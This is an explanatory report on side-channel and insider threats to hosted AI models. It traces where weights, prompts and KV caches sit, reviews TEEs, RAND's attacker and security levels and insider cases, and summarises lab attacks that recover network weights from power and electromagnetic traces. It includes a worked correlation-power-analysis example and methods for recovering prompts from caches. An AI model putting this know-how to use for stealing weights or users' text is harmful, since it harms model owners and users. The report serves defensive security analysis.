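# Side-channel attacks on hosted AI models by data-centre insiders and over the network

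## Hosted AI models and the people who can observe them

In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers secret information from how a computer behaves while handling that information. They might measure how long a task takes, how much power a chip draws or the size of the messages the computer sends. Encryption keys are the classic target. With hosted AI models, attackers can also target the model itself and the text that people type into it.

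A hosted model runs on servers in a data centre, and its users reach it over the internet. Its most valuable part is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

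Companies that train AI models often do not own the machines that run them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting model weights on rented hardware, notes that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral give up physical control when they serve their models from other companies' data centres. Users also send private text to machines they will never see. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a three-way "trust dilemma" among users, model owners and data-centre operators. What each observer can learn depends on where the secrets are at each moment, as the path of a single chatbot request shows.

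### One request, from keyboard to reply

The server loads the model's weights before any request arrives. They start as a file in storage, which a careful owner encrypts. At start-up the server copies them into the main memory of its host processor, the ordinary CPU that runs the operating system, and then over an internal link called PCIe to the accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. The weights stay unchanged in each accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a very fast memory in the same package as the chip, for as long as the service runs. On the test machine that Jain and colleagues used, traffic on the link peaked at about 6 gigabytes per second during loading, against a capacity of 32, and stayed low afterwards. Someone watching that link would therefore see the weights only when the server starts or restarts.

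When a user sends a question to a hosted model, their device encrypts it with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. Anyone on the route between the device and the data centre can see addresses, message sizes and times, but not the words. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements for decrypting the question. In the simpler one, the service provider decrypts it on arrival and passes it on inside its own network. In the stricter one, only a protected area on the server that runs the model can decrypt it.

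The question next reaches a gateway, the software that receives requests and routes them to a suitable server. The gateway also counts usage, limits how fast a customer may send requests and filters content. Guo and Tomlinson note that security and audit rules often require operators to log both requests and answers. In the simpler arrangement, the question is therefore readable at the gateway, and a copy may remain in a log.

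On the chosen server, the host processor splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each one's number in a fixed vocabulary. It sends the numbers over PCIe to the accelerator, which works in two phases. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cloud companies run language models, describes the first phase, prefill, as processing the whole prompt in parallel, limited by the chip's arithmetic units. In the second phase, decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token requires a pass over all the weights, so memory speed becomes the limit. A user can tell the phases apart by timing the response. Time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer, mostly reflects prefill, and the gaps between later tokens reflect decoding.

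Decoding would be far slower without the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that spares the model from reprocessing earlier text. For the token at position $i$, with internal representation $x_i$, each layer of the model computes a key and a value,

$$k_i = x_i W_k^{\top}, \qquad v_i = x_i W_v^{\top},$$

where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are part of the weights. (Most current models also rotate the key to mark its position.) The accelerator keeps these pairs in HBM beside the weights and adds a pair for every token. The cache grows in step with the length of the conversation, and Noor and colleagues put it at tens of gigabytes per session for long ones.

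The answer returns along the same path as the question. The host processor converts each token number into text, and the service encrypts the text and sends it as a stream of small packets, often while the model is still generating the rest of the sentence. Encryption hides the words from anyone watching the network, but not the timing and sizes of the packets.

The operator may keep the KV cache after the reply ends, so that if the user sends a follow-up question, the old results can be reloaded instead of computed again. Because HBM is scarce, the cache may be moved elsewhere. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, moves cache data from the accelerator into host memory, and from there to disks, cloud storage or other servers. In the paper's benchmark, two Nvidia H100 accelerators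 could hold the caches of about 64 long conversations. Past 128 conversations, the host's memory was also full, and keeping the overflow on disk more than doubled throughput compared with the alternatives. Operators therefore have a strong commercial reason to spread this data over more places.

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) claims that operators almost always process, transmit and store the KV cache without encryption, because encrypting gigabytes would slow the service too much. This seems too broad for storage. OpenAI writes in its developer guide that it may keep encrypted keys and values on storage local to the GPU, for up to 24 hours on some models, and Microsoft describes similar offloading on Azure. OpenAI also stresses, accurately, that the cache holds keys and values and not the tokens themselves. But Luo and colleagues showed that a person with both the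 cache and the weights can recover the prompt by running candidate tokens through their own copy of the model and checking which one reproduces the stored numbers. An unencrypted KV cache therefore deserves about as much protection as the prompt it came from.

### Where encryption stops

Encryption protects the weights on disk and the prompt as it crosses the network, but a chip needs both in unencrypted form to multiply the prompt's numbers by the model's. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that it is not yet fast enough for models of this size. Every secret on the path above is therefore unencrypted in some chip for some time, and the weights of a busy model are unencrypted nearly all the time.

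The industry's main defence is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose contents are meant to stay hidden from the machine's operator. The processor blocks the operating system from reading the area's memory and switches off debugging tools that could expose it. Running workloads inside TEEs is called confidential computing, and Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips that support versions of it. Attestation gives a remote customer evidence that the protection is on. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key that should never leave the device. The customer releases the key that unlocks the weights or the prompt only after checking the signature and comparing the fingerprint with the expected one. Jain and colleagues cite delays of roughly 10 to 20 percent from this protection and write that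 most models run without it today, though they give no count.

### What makes something a side channel

A TEE is supposed to block direct access to the data, but it leaves indirect routes open. The *side channel* entry in NIST's glossary of security terms covers inferences from a program's running time or memory use, and from accidental effects of the hardware such as changes in power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Similarly, a neighbour who reads a house's outdoor electricity meter every hour can work out when the family gets up, cooks and goes on holiday without looking inside, even though the meter is there for billing.

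Copying a model from memory is different from inferring information about it from power or timing. Jain and colleagues extracted the contents of GPU memory using modified driver software, an attack that other researchers had already published. The bytes they obtained were the model's weights, out of order, and they reassembled models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours. A working access control would have stopped them.

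Guo and Tomlinson define a distillation attack as sending a model large numbers of questions, collecting the answers, and training a smaller and cheaper model to respond in the same way. The attacker uses the service much as its designers intended and gets an imitation of the model without obtaining the original weights. A side channel can in principle reveal the original weights, but usually only in parts and with errors.

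An interposer, a device placed between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic, can be used for both copying and inference. It copies the data directly when the traffic is unencrypted. If the processor encrypts what it writes, the device captures only encrypted values, and the attacker has to infer the contents from patterns in them. Intel (2025) describes an inference attack of this kind, in which researchers built a dictionary that matched encrypted values to their originals.

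### Four observers

Four kinds of people are in a position to pick up such signals, and they differ a great deal in what they can reach.

| Observer | What they can measure | What they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Physical insider: staff or contractors with hands-on access to the servers | Power draw, electromagnetic emissions and memory traffic at close range | Weights, architecture, prompts and answers, and the keys that protect them |
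| Host administrator: controls the software beneath a customer's virtual machine | Patterns of memory access, use of the processor's caches, power and temperature reports | Prompts and answers, and possibly architecture |
| Co-tenant: another customer on the same physical machine | Delays and contention in shared chips, memory and links | Architecture, and traces of other customers' activity |
| Network observer or ordinary API user | Sizes and times of encrypted packets, or the delay of their own replies | Topics or fragments of other people's prompts and answers |

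An insider with physical access can observe the most. A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it is multiplying, so someone with a trace (one recording of a physical signal during a computation) can test guesses about a secret weight against it. This method is called correlation power analysis. Guo and Tomlinson rate insiders as a critical risk to AI data centres, but their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, its perimeter and its personnel to a separate effort.

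A host administrator on an unprotected machine hardly needs a side channel, since they can read the memory of a customer's virtual machine directly. TEEs exist largely to prevent this, leaving the administrator to rely on indirect signals. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on hiding memory access patterns, summarises an attack called TDXRay against Intel's version of a TEE. The memory stayed encrypted, but the attackers could see from the host which parts of it the program accessed as it looked up each token. They used that sequence to rebuild users' prompts with over 90 percent similarity to the originals. The administrator can also read power figures remotely, because a small management processor on the motherboard reports them independently of the operating system. These figures are meant for maintenance and are reported far too slowly to follow individual calculations.

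Co-tenants are probably less of a threat to the biggest models than the general literature on cloud security suggests. Guo and Tomlinson warn that operators may divide one accelerator among several customers, and that if a chip's memory is not cleared between jobs, it can expose one customer's leftover data to the next. The second case is copying, by the definitions above. Jain and colleagues observe that large language models usually occupy whole servers because they need all the memory. A small model on a shared accelerator is therefore more likely to be attacked by a co-tenant.

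The network observer and the ordinary API user (a customer who sends requests to the model from their own software) are both outsiders. A network observer, at an internet provider for instance, sees other people's traffic but cannot read it, while an API user can read replies but sees only their own. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, sorts the known attacks on chatbots into three types. The first infers what a user typed or received from the length and timing of packets. The second exploits speed-ups whose effect depends on the text, such as speculative decoding, in which several tokens are drafted cheaply and the main model checks them together. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports research that used the resulting packet sizes to identify queries with over 90 percent accuracy. The third type exploits caches and is the most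 accessible to an API user. *CachePrune* (2026) explains that if a service shares prompt caching across customers, an unusually fast reply can reveal to the sender that somebody else recently submitted the same text. All three types threaten users' privacy, but none recovers the model's weights.

One person can hold more than one of these roles, and may then be more dangerous than an attacker with only one. A technician, for example, could open an ordinary account and send the model chosen questions while measuring the chip that processes them. The physical attack TEE.fail needs a similar combination. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must attach hardware and also take control of the operating system's kernel, which is access more typical of a host administrator.

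### What changes when the observer can touch the machine

What an observer can measure depends first on their distance from the hardware. Electromagnetic emissions weaken quickly with distance from a chip, and a power reading for a whole rack combines the activity of many chips. A person at the open server can isolate the signal from a single component.

They can also repeat their measurements. If each recording contains the same signal plus random noise, averaging $N$ recordings preserves the signal and reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so ten thousand recordings reduce it a hundredfold. Jain and colleagues emphasise that a deployed model's weights do not change over millions of requests, so an observer can measure the same secret values every time. A user's prompt may be processed only once, so repetition helps much more against the model than against any particular conversation.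 Repetition does not overcome another obstacle, which is that a large model is spread over many accelerators and any one chip holds only a share of it.

An insider's most awkward advantage is the ability to add hardware that software cannot detect. A security program identifies a server's components by querying them over the machine's own connections, but a device that only listens need not respond and leaves nothing in the logs. Jain and colleagues discuss Hermes, an earlier attack whose inventors reported reconstructing neural networks losslessly from PCIe traffic alone. The test of Hermes by Jain's team is weaker evidence because they had no snooping hardware and replayed simulated traffic instead.

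Attestation does not fill this gap, because it covers the device and its loaded software but gives a remote customer no information about what else is in the room. Physical access may even undermine attestation. SecurityWeek reports that in TEE.fail, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted attestation keys by placing an interposer between processor and memory. Customers rely on signatures made with these keys, so an attacker who has them can run a workload with no protection and still present a valid certificate for it.

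Intel responded that its technology is still not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. The two highest security levels in a report by the research institute RAND, meant for models whose theft would be most dangerous, require a TEE to include protection against physical attack, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A developer that rents Intel servers and wants to meet that standard will have to get this protection from something other than the processor.

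## Expert threat assessments and the public record of insider cases

The security levels that call for protection against physical attack come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study of how attackers could steal the weights of the most capable models and what it would take to stop them. It scores side channels, break-ins and bribery on one scale, so readers can see how side channels rank against other ways to steal a model.

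### How RAND produced its estimates

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people: 14 who worked at leading AI companies (eight of them in information security), 12 security specialists from government and industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider-threat specialists. From the interviews and published literature, RAND compiled 38 "attack vectors", distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building.

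The great majority of these attacks had already succeeded somewhere, though usually against targets other than AI models. The team also included some newer attacks that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few supported only by several experts' testimony that states had used the method in operations that never became public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, but leaving it out would have biased the list towards attacks whose perpetrators were caught.

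RAND then defined five classes of attacker by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and a matching security level for each (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3, for instance, should probably stop an OC3 attacker. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The table lists a few of the measures relevant to insiders and to emanations, which are the radio waves, sound and other signals that escape from working equipment.

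| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Matching level, with some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: ordinary access controls and a cloud provider's data centre |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: guarded buildings and logs of all sensitive interactions |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3: software interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme, searches for unauthorised devices |
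| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level organisations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | SL4: confidential computing and protection against the simplest emanation attacks |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: completely isolated storage, with noise and delays added to disguise side-channel signals |

RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a standard. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. No system could meet SL5 when the study appeared, because several of the measures it requires did not yet exist.

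To estimate how feasible each attack was, the team asked the experts for scores from 1 to 5, showed them draft results and then brought them together in workshops. A score of $s$ stands for a chance of success between $20(s-1)$ and $20s$ percent, for a single operation against a single target. These are the scores that matter most for insiders and side channels:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
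|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Defeating protections built into the hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribing or persuading someone inside | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as an employee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

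A well-funded criminal group would thus have a 60 to 80 percent chance of some success through bribery and at most a 20 percent chance through side channels. Even a top-priority state operation would have only a 40 to 60 percent chance through side channels.

RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if it does not deliver them. Stealing a password or key is enough. RAND also assumes the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences, so a company that has invested more in security should fare better than the table implies.

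All of these numbers are expert judgements, not measurements of how often the attacks succeed. RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 attacks, so the side-channel scores rest on fewer than 32 opinions, possibly far fewer. RAND names side channels as one of the two attacks on which views differed most. The published figures do not show whether a 2 in the table reflects general agreement on 2 or a split between 1s and 4s. The scores describe feasibility in 2024, before TEE.fail was published.

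The OC3 column is the hardest to apply to a data-centre technician because it groups insiders with crime syndicates and scores each attack by whichever is better at it. The side-channel score also includes the chance that the attacker can complete any preliminary steps, which for most attackers means getting near the machine. A technician already has that access and mainly lacks expertise, which a foreign intelligence service in need of someone in the building could supply. RAND's table has no category for the two working together, and its feasibility estimates exclude combinations of attacks. The side-channel scores are therefore probably too low for such a pair.

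RAND generally assigns a defence to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the corresponding attack. Side channels first score above 1 at OC4, so specific protection against emanations begins at SL4. A company that reaches SL3, the level meant to stop insiders, has searched its premises for unauthorised devices but has not shielded anything. That is reasonable if the insider is a disgruntled employee acting alone, but less so if a state has recruited the employee.

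### How other assessments treat insiders and emanations

Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST covers insiders more broadly than RAND does, but hardly covers emanations. They count as insiders any employees, contractors and administrators who steal, sabotage or accidentally expose models and training data. They also include autonomous AI agents, because an agent working inside the data centre has trusted access too. Their main remedies are confidential computing and "zero trust", a design in which every person, device and program must continuously prove its identity and permissions, even inside the network.

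Guo and Tomlinson mention side channels three times in the draft, as a risk of virtual machines, as a risk of sharing hardware between customers, and as one way credentials can leak from a server's management processor. They do not discuss someone measuring a chip's power use or radiation from outside, probably in part because the draft's scope is limited. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026, and the latest version on its website in late August was the original of 27 July, so the final document may differ.

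*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has nearly the opposite emphasis. It draws on input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. Its executive summary lists side channels first among three neglected techniques; the other two are tampering with hardware before installation and smuggling stolen weights out of the data centre. The list has no separate entry for insiders. IAPS is mainly concerned with states such as China and Russia, and recommends that governments fund research into hardening AI chips against side channels.

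IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is "likely poorly defended" against such attacks, and adds that independent researchers have difficulty studying the chips because their designs are secret. This weakens the judgement a little, since few outsiders can confirm that the defences are poor. But secrecy is not evidence that the chips are well defended, and a well-funded state has more ways around it than a university laboratory does.

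RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and IAPS regards side channels as urgent. But none of the three assessments considers the combination most relevant here, a technician with measuring equipment. The NIST draft covers trusted staff but not emanations, IAPS's summary does the reverse, and RAND scores the two separately.

### Why copying usually comes first

One objection to worrying about this technician is that an insider who can read the weights can copy them instead of inferring them.

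The difference in effort is enormous. A model that occupies one terabyte contains $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a side channel yielded a thousand correct bits per second without interruption. Recovering the whole model would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^3} = 8 \times 10^9 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 250 years. At the 6 gigabytes per second that Jain and colleagues recorded while a model was loading, copying the same file takes under three minutes, although getting it out of the building would take longer. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak all of a model's weights through a side channel, for just this reason.

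An encryption key is much smaller than the weights, often 256 bits, and would leak in about a quarter of a second at the same hypothetical rate. RAND therefore treats side channels mainly as a way to steal the key that decrypts the weights, or the credentials that give access to them. A thief who steals the key must still copy the encrypted file, so this kind of attack would suit an insider who can obtain encrypted disks or backups but cannot read them.

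The objection is strongest for host administrators, since most models reportedly still run without a TEE. Even where the main copy is well protected, there may be others. RAND mentions backups, researchers' local copies and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) left over from training, and scores the search for them at 5 for state attackers. Anyone planning a theft would look for a forgotten copy before trying to interpret a chip's power use.

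This argument is weaker for technicians, who may handle the servers every day without having an account on them, but they too have easier options than a side channel. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. A keylogger, a device or program that records typing, can capture an administrator's password. Both methods involve tampering, and neither requires statistical analysis of faint signals.

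An insider may also consider the risk of being caught, since copying a terabyte tends to leave a record. RAND expects companies to log every sensitive interaction with the weights from SL2 upwards, and adds automated checks for unusual behaviour at SL3. An insider who expects to keep their job or fears prosecution might accept a slower method that avoids those logs. They would still have to bring in the equipment and leave it near the server, which SL3's searches are meant to prevent.

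Good security also changes the comparison. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on "the low tens", which would leave fewer people worth bribing, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave any system that holds the weights. Supporters considered this incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while opponents considered it ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. The limit relies on the model's large size, which IAPS also regards as an unusual advantage for the defender. It makes stealing a terabyte slow and conspicuous but does almost nothing to protect a 256-bit key.

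The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, but they did not consider it ready for production in 2024. Once it is in place and working, side channels and hardware attacks are among the few options left to an attacker, and the keys inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) become an obvious target. The objection is therefore largely right about most models today, but it will become less so as the industry adopts the defences RAND recommends. A company that has not yet restricted ordinary copying should do so before buying shielding.

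The same reasoning applies to a model's architecture, the design that determines how its weights fit together. An architecture is small enough to leak through a slow channel, but an engineer can also remember it, and many engineers need to know it. Asking or bribing one of them would normally be simpler than a side-channel attack. RAND has since extended its framework to cover research ideas of this sort, with 44 attack vectors and five separate security levels for them.

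### What the public record contains

Most of the insider cases in RAND's collection involve people who passed on information their jobs already let them see, so they had no need for side-channel measurements. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI considers the most damaging spy in its history, said he did it for money. The closest corporate example is Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer accused of sending confidential material to China.

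Some losses don't involve spying. Someone stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal records of 17.5 million people. RAND also counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The companies could not get the weights back once they were circulating.

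The physical cases are fewer but more instructive for a data centre. In London, attackers posing as overnight janitors got enough access to install keyloggers on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, depended on a mechanic who plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer at the Natanz plant. The planners allegedly set up several front companies to get him into the plant. In the one break-in at a commercial data centre that RAND cites, attackers in Chicago overpowered a guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the building's fourth burglary in two years.

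RAND found that almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 data breaches reported in the United States had some physical element. That figure probably overstates the share that resembles the bank case, because the underlying database's definition of "physical" may be looser than RAND's, and the database includes lost or stolen equipment as well as deliberate tampering.

Spies have also used side channels, mostly against encryption equipment. According to RAND, the CIA studied the emanations of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. The US Navy warned in a 1988 manual that foreign governments were continually attacking American communications in this way. RAND also cites a book that describes industrial espionage by the same means. Such attacks have since become cheaper. In one experiment, researchers used about $3,000 worth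 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room.

None of RAND's side-channel examples is the theft of an AI model, and its lists of physical intrusions and human spies do not include a data-centre employee who stole one by any method. RAND finished collecting examples in mid-2024, when research on side channels against AI models was, in its words, "still nascent".

This silence is weak evidence that such thefts do not happen. Suppose that a successful theft has a chance $d$ of becoming public. If exactly one theft may have occurred, the absence of any public case multiplies the odds that it did by

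$$1 - d.$$

With $d$ at 10 percent, someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that a theft had happened should lower that only to about 47 percent after finding no public cases. The lack of public cases is stronger evidence against many side-channel thefts than against a few, because if there had been twenty independent thefts, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 percent.

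There are good reasons to think $d$ is small. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions by such groups last for years before discovery. Victims may also keep quiet. IAPS writes that most AI companies have no duty to report security incidents, and that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it had concluded that the attacker acted alone. A side-channel theft would be harder to notice than these intrusions, since the victim still has the model, no file has left through the network and the logs look normal.

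A side channel can stay out of the public record for decades. American officials learned during the Second World War that equipment could leak secrets through its emanations, and governments went on to exploit the effect and defend against it, but the first unclassified paper on the subject did not appear until 1985.

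## Laboratory measurements of power and electromagnetic leakage

Academic researchers showed in the 1990s that a smartcard's timing and power use could reveal its encryption keys. Since 2019, several groups have used the same methods to try to recover the weights of neural networks. They worked on hardware they owned and could take apart, which is much easier than attacking a server in use.

### Why switching bits leaks

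A chip represents each bit as a voltage on a tiny wire, high for 1 and low for 0. To change a 0 into a 1, charge has to flow from the power supply onto the wire, and changing it back drains the charge away. If the wire has capacitance $C$ and the supply has voltage $V$, going up and down once uses the energy

$$E = C V^2.$$

A bit uses almost no power unless its value is changing. The current a chip draws at any moment therefore depends on how many bits are changing, which depends on the numbers the chip is handling.

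A changing current also produces a changing magnetic field, and some of the energy escapes as radio waves, so power and electromagnetic recordings contain much the same information. The main practical difference is that one power supply feeds the whole chip, while a small electromagnetic sensor close to the chip's surface picks up some areas more strongly than others.

To exploit the effect, an attacker needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts the signal from the data. The Hamming weight of a number is the count of ones in its binary form:

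$$HW(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th bit. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 3. The Hamming distance between two numbers is the count of positions in which their bits differ:

$$HD(a,b) = HW(a \oplus b),$$

where $\oplus$ marks each position where the two disagree. Between 13 (1101) and 6 (0110) it is also 3.

The Hamming distance suits a register, a small storage slot in the processor, because replacing one number with another flips exactly the bits that differ. The Hamming weight suits a set of wires that the chip resets to zero before every transfer, since the number of flips then equals the number of ones. Both models are crude because they assume that every bit flip uses the same energy and ignore the rest of the chip, but an attacker with many recordings only needs predictions that are right on average.

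### Testing a guess against the measurements

Correlation power analysis uses these predictions to test guesses at a secret value. Suppose a chip multiplies an input $x$, which the attacker knows, by a weight $w$, which they don't. The attacker records one trace for each of many inputs. They then pick a candidate value for the weight, calculate its product with each input, and use the leakage model to convert each product into a predicted signal. Finally, they compare the predictions with the traces, and repeat the process for every other candidate using the same traces.

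The comparison uses Pearson's correlation coefficient. For predictions $h_i$ and measurements $t_i$ with averages $\bar h$ and $\bar t$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}.$$

A value near 1 means that the two rise and fall together, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

In a toy example, a chip's secret weight is either 3 or 5. The attacker feeds the chip five inputs and measures its power, in arbitrary units, as it stores each product of input and weight.

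| Input | Measured power | Product if the weight is 3 | Ones | Product if the weight is 5 | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 3 = 11 | 2 | 5 = 101 | 2 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 9 = 1001 | 2 | 15 = 1111 | 4 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 15 = 1111 | 4 | 25 = 11001 | 3 |
| 6 | 12.2 | 18 = 10010 | 2 | 30 = 11110 | 4 |
| 7 | 12.9 | 21 = 10101 | 3 | 35 = 100011 | 3 |

The predictions for a weight of 3 have a correlation of 0.98 with the measurements, and those for 5 have a correlation of −0.23, so the weight is 3. No single measurement would have been enough to identify the weight, because the first and last inputs give the same prediction for both candidates, and a little noise could have hidden the difference on any of the other three.

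If 6 is added as a third candidate, the attacker cannot distinguish it from 3 using the Hamming-weight model, however many traces they collect. Multiplying by 6 instead of 3 doubles every product, which in binary shifts the digits one place to the left and leaves the number of ones unchanged. Real attacks also face this ambiguity.

Real signals are also far weaker. A correlation calculated from $N$ traces has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the true correlation is 0.01, it is lost in the error of about 0.03 from a thousand traces, but a million traces reduce the error to about 0.001, small enough to detect the correlation clearly. Attackers often need more traces than this estimate suggests, because wrong candidates close to the true weight predict almost the same signal.

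A neural network adds up many products, and guessing all the weights in a sum together would be hopeless. But the chip builds the sum in steps,

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j,$$

and each intermediate result, or partial sum, leaks in its turn. An attacker who has worked out the earlier weights knows $s_{j-1}$ and needs to guess only $w_j$. A small image filter with nine 16-bit weights has $2^{144}$ possible settings, but taking its weights one at a time requires fewer than 600,000 guesses.

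Attacks on encryption use the same method. An attacker can often test a 256-bit key one byte at a time, in 32 rounds of 256 guesses. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of this research by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), points out that neural networks are less regular, with weights that may leak differently from layer to layer, and that changes in numerical precision and hardware scheduling add noise to the traces.

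### From microcontrollers to graphics chips

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) extended the method to neural networks in *CSI NN*. They ran small networks on two microcontrollers, the simple processors found in fitness trackers and household devices, and recorded electromagnetic emissions after opening the chip packages. They assumed an attacker who can send known inputs to the device but does not know the network's design.

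Much of the network's design was visible in the recordings. The team could count neurons by eye because a multiplication looks different from an activation function, the step that transforms a neuron's sum before passing it on. They identified the activation functions by how long each took. On the simpler chip, the common function ReLU took about 6 microseconds, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, took over 800. Layer boundaries were harder to see, so the team found them by testing whether a neuron's signal fitted better with the network's inputs or with the outputs of neurons they had already solved.

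The attack on individual weights used 1,000 traces on the simpler chip and needed about twice as many on the newer 32-bit chip, which ran at 84 megahertz. Measurements of a network for recognising small colour pictures were noisier, and the attack needed between 10,000 and 50,000 traces, depending on which intermediate value it targeted.

The copies worked almost as well as the originals. One network, with four hidden layers of 200 neurons, classified handwritten digits with 98.16 percent accuracy, and its copy reached 98.15 percent. The picture classifier's accuracy was 78.47 percent, and its copy's was 78.11 percent. A network with the digit classifier's shape has about 279,000 weights; Batina and colleagues report an average error of 0.0025 per weight instead of a count of exact matches. In one test the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. An error that small barely affects a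 neural network, although it would make a recovered encryption key useless.

Graphics processors are a harder target because they run many calculations at once and their timing varies between runs. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) reported the first recovery of weights from such chips through a physical side channel, using two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are small computers meant for devices such as drones and smart cameras. The attack assumes unrestricted physical access to the board, knowledge of the network's architecture and an identical board on which to study the leakage beforehand. Assuming the architecture is known is reasonable because other work had already addressed how an attacker could learn it. Maia, Xiao and colleagues, for instance, studied the magnetic signal around a graphics processor's power cable as a way to expose a network's design.

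The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with several million parameters, which the team filled with random weights instead of trained ones.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |

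The 8-bit attack needed about 300,000 traces on average, fewer than the upper limits suggest. When the team used a batch of 16 inputs instead of a single input, 500,000 traces were enough. A small chip can execute only a limited number of operations at once, so a larger batch mostly makes the computation longer rather than adding noise at each step.

Calculating the weights from the traces is a bigger obstacle than recording the traces. Horvath and colleagues needed five or six minutes of computing per weight once they had aligned the traces. At six minutes each, a million weights would take one machine over eleven years, although the work is easy to split among many machines.

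The 8-bit attack also became much harder after the first layer because the chip combined four products there before storing a result, leaving $2^{32}$ possible combinations to test instead of 256. An attacker who can set three of the four inputs to zero can again test one weight at a time, and the team used this method on a separate single-layer network. They did not show whether it can be extended to deeper layers, whose inputs the attacker controls only indirectly. The team judged that extracting a complete model was beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state, which is plausible for EfficientNet's few million parameters. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised customers to prevent physical access, which in a data centre means controlling staff access.

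### *Kraken* and the Tensor Cores

*BarraCUDA* targeted the general-purpose units of a graphics processor, but large language models do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, which multiply two small blocks of numbers together in a single instruction. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reported the first recovery of weights from Tensor Cores.

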